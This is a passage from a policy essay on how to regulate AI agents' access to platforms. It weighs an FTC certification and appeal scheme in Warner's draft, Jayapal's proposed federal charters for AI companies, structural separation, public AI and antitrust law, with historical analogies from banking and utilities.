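Evidence from the railroads on whether industry captures its regulators is mixed, but capture by the White House is now a more pressing concern. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in the summer of 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may fire the heads of agencies like the FTC at will, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. Ben Rossen, a lawyer quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, concludes that Congress could not protect the leaders of a new AI commission from such firings either. A president who has called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" could therefore remove an official who ruled in its favor.

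The policy analyst Dean Ball would have elected governments decide how safe is safe enough, and private technical bodies under government supervision work out how to measure it. Auditors could measure gaps in speed and quality under the same arrangement, but they might come to depend on the firms that pay them. Warner's draft bars the FTC from recognizing a certifier that gets most of its revenue from one provider or platform, but a certifier that got 30 percent from each of the three largest would pass.

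The FTC is still the best choice for access disputes because it already handles both competition and deception, but the draft needs changes. The FTC or a certifier would have up to 180 days to evaluate a new agent company's registration. A platform could then deny the agent on security grounds, and the company would have 14 days to fix the problem. The company could appeal, but the draft sets no deadline for a decision. The FTC could overturn the denial only if it was arbitrary or if the platform's own information didn't support it. That standard is generous to a platform owner that may be excluding a competitor.

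The draft counts each affected user as a separate violation, and the maximum fine for breaking an FTC rule is more than $50,000 per violation. Wrongly blocking an agent with 100,000 users could in theory cost a platform over $5 billion, and a cautious platform might admit a dangerous agent to avoid that risk. Smaller penalties and a 30-day deadline would work better. Rejected companies should also be able to sue, in case the FTC declines to act for political reasons.

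### Other routes

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she released on October 1, 2026 that is not yet a bill, would change the industry much more. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority. Charters would need renewal every ten years. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown.

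Jayapal argues in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026) that AI's dangers are connected and come from the industry's structure and profit motives, so government should set conditions before anyone gets hurt. This is a serious argument, because an access rule doesn't address a model that is equally dangerous to every customer. But requiring Congress to approve each company would invite favoritism. New York's legislature used to vote on each bank's charter. After years of complaints that charters went to political allies, the state opened banking in 1838 to anyone who met general conditions. A charter that a hostile administration could threaten would also have given the Pentagon much more leverage over Anthropic. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear whether the small company with the booking agent would need a charter.

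Structural separation alone would leave fewer decisions to regulators, but it may be more vulnerable under the First Amendment than it looks. In 1994 the Fourth Circuit struck down a law that barred telephone companies from selling their own video programming to their telephone customers, because it stopped them from speaking in that medium. Congress repealed the ban before the Supreme Court decided the issue. A cloud company forced to give up its models could make the same argument, while an equal-treatment rule would let it keep both its cloud business and its models.

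Publicly owned AI would avoid the problem of forcing private firms to serve anyone. A government could run its own data center and offer an open-weight model at cost, which would help show whether private prices were reasonable. As the owner, it would have to obey the First Amendment, so it could not turn customers away for their opinions. Keeping up with the frontier would cost billions a year, and the budget would depend on each new Congress. A public system would not replace access rules. Elbow Lake built a public electricity system and still needed Otter Tail's lines, and an agent on a public model would still need Amazon, Apple and United to give it access.

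Relying on antitrust law alone would require no new agency and burden nobody without proof of harm to competition. Antitrust law has already survived a First Amendment challenge. When the Associated Press claimed that the First Amendment protected its membership rules, the Supreme Court answered that "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing is not" guaranteed by the Constitution. But antitrust law would have given Windsurf little help, because Anthropic acted alone and had no monopoly.
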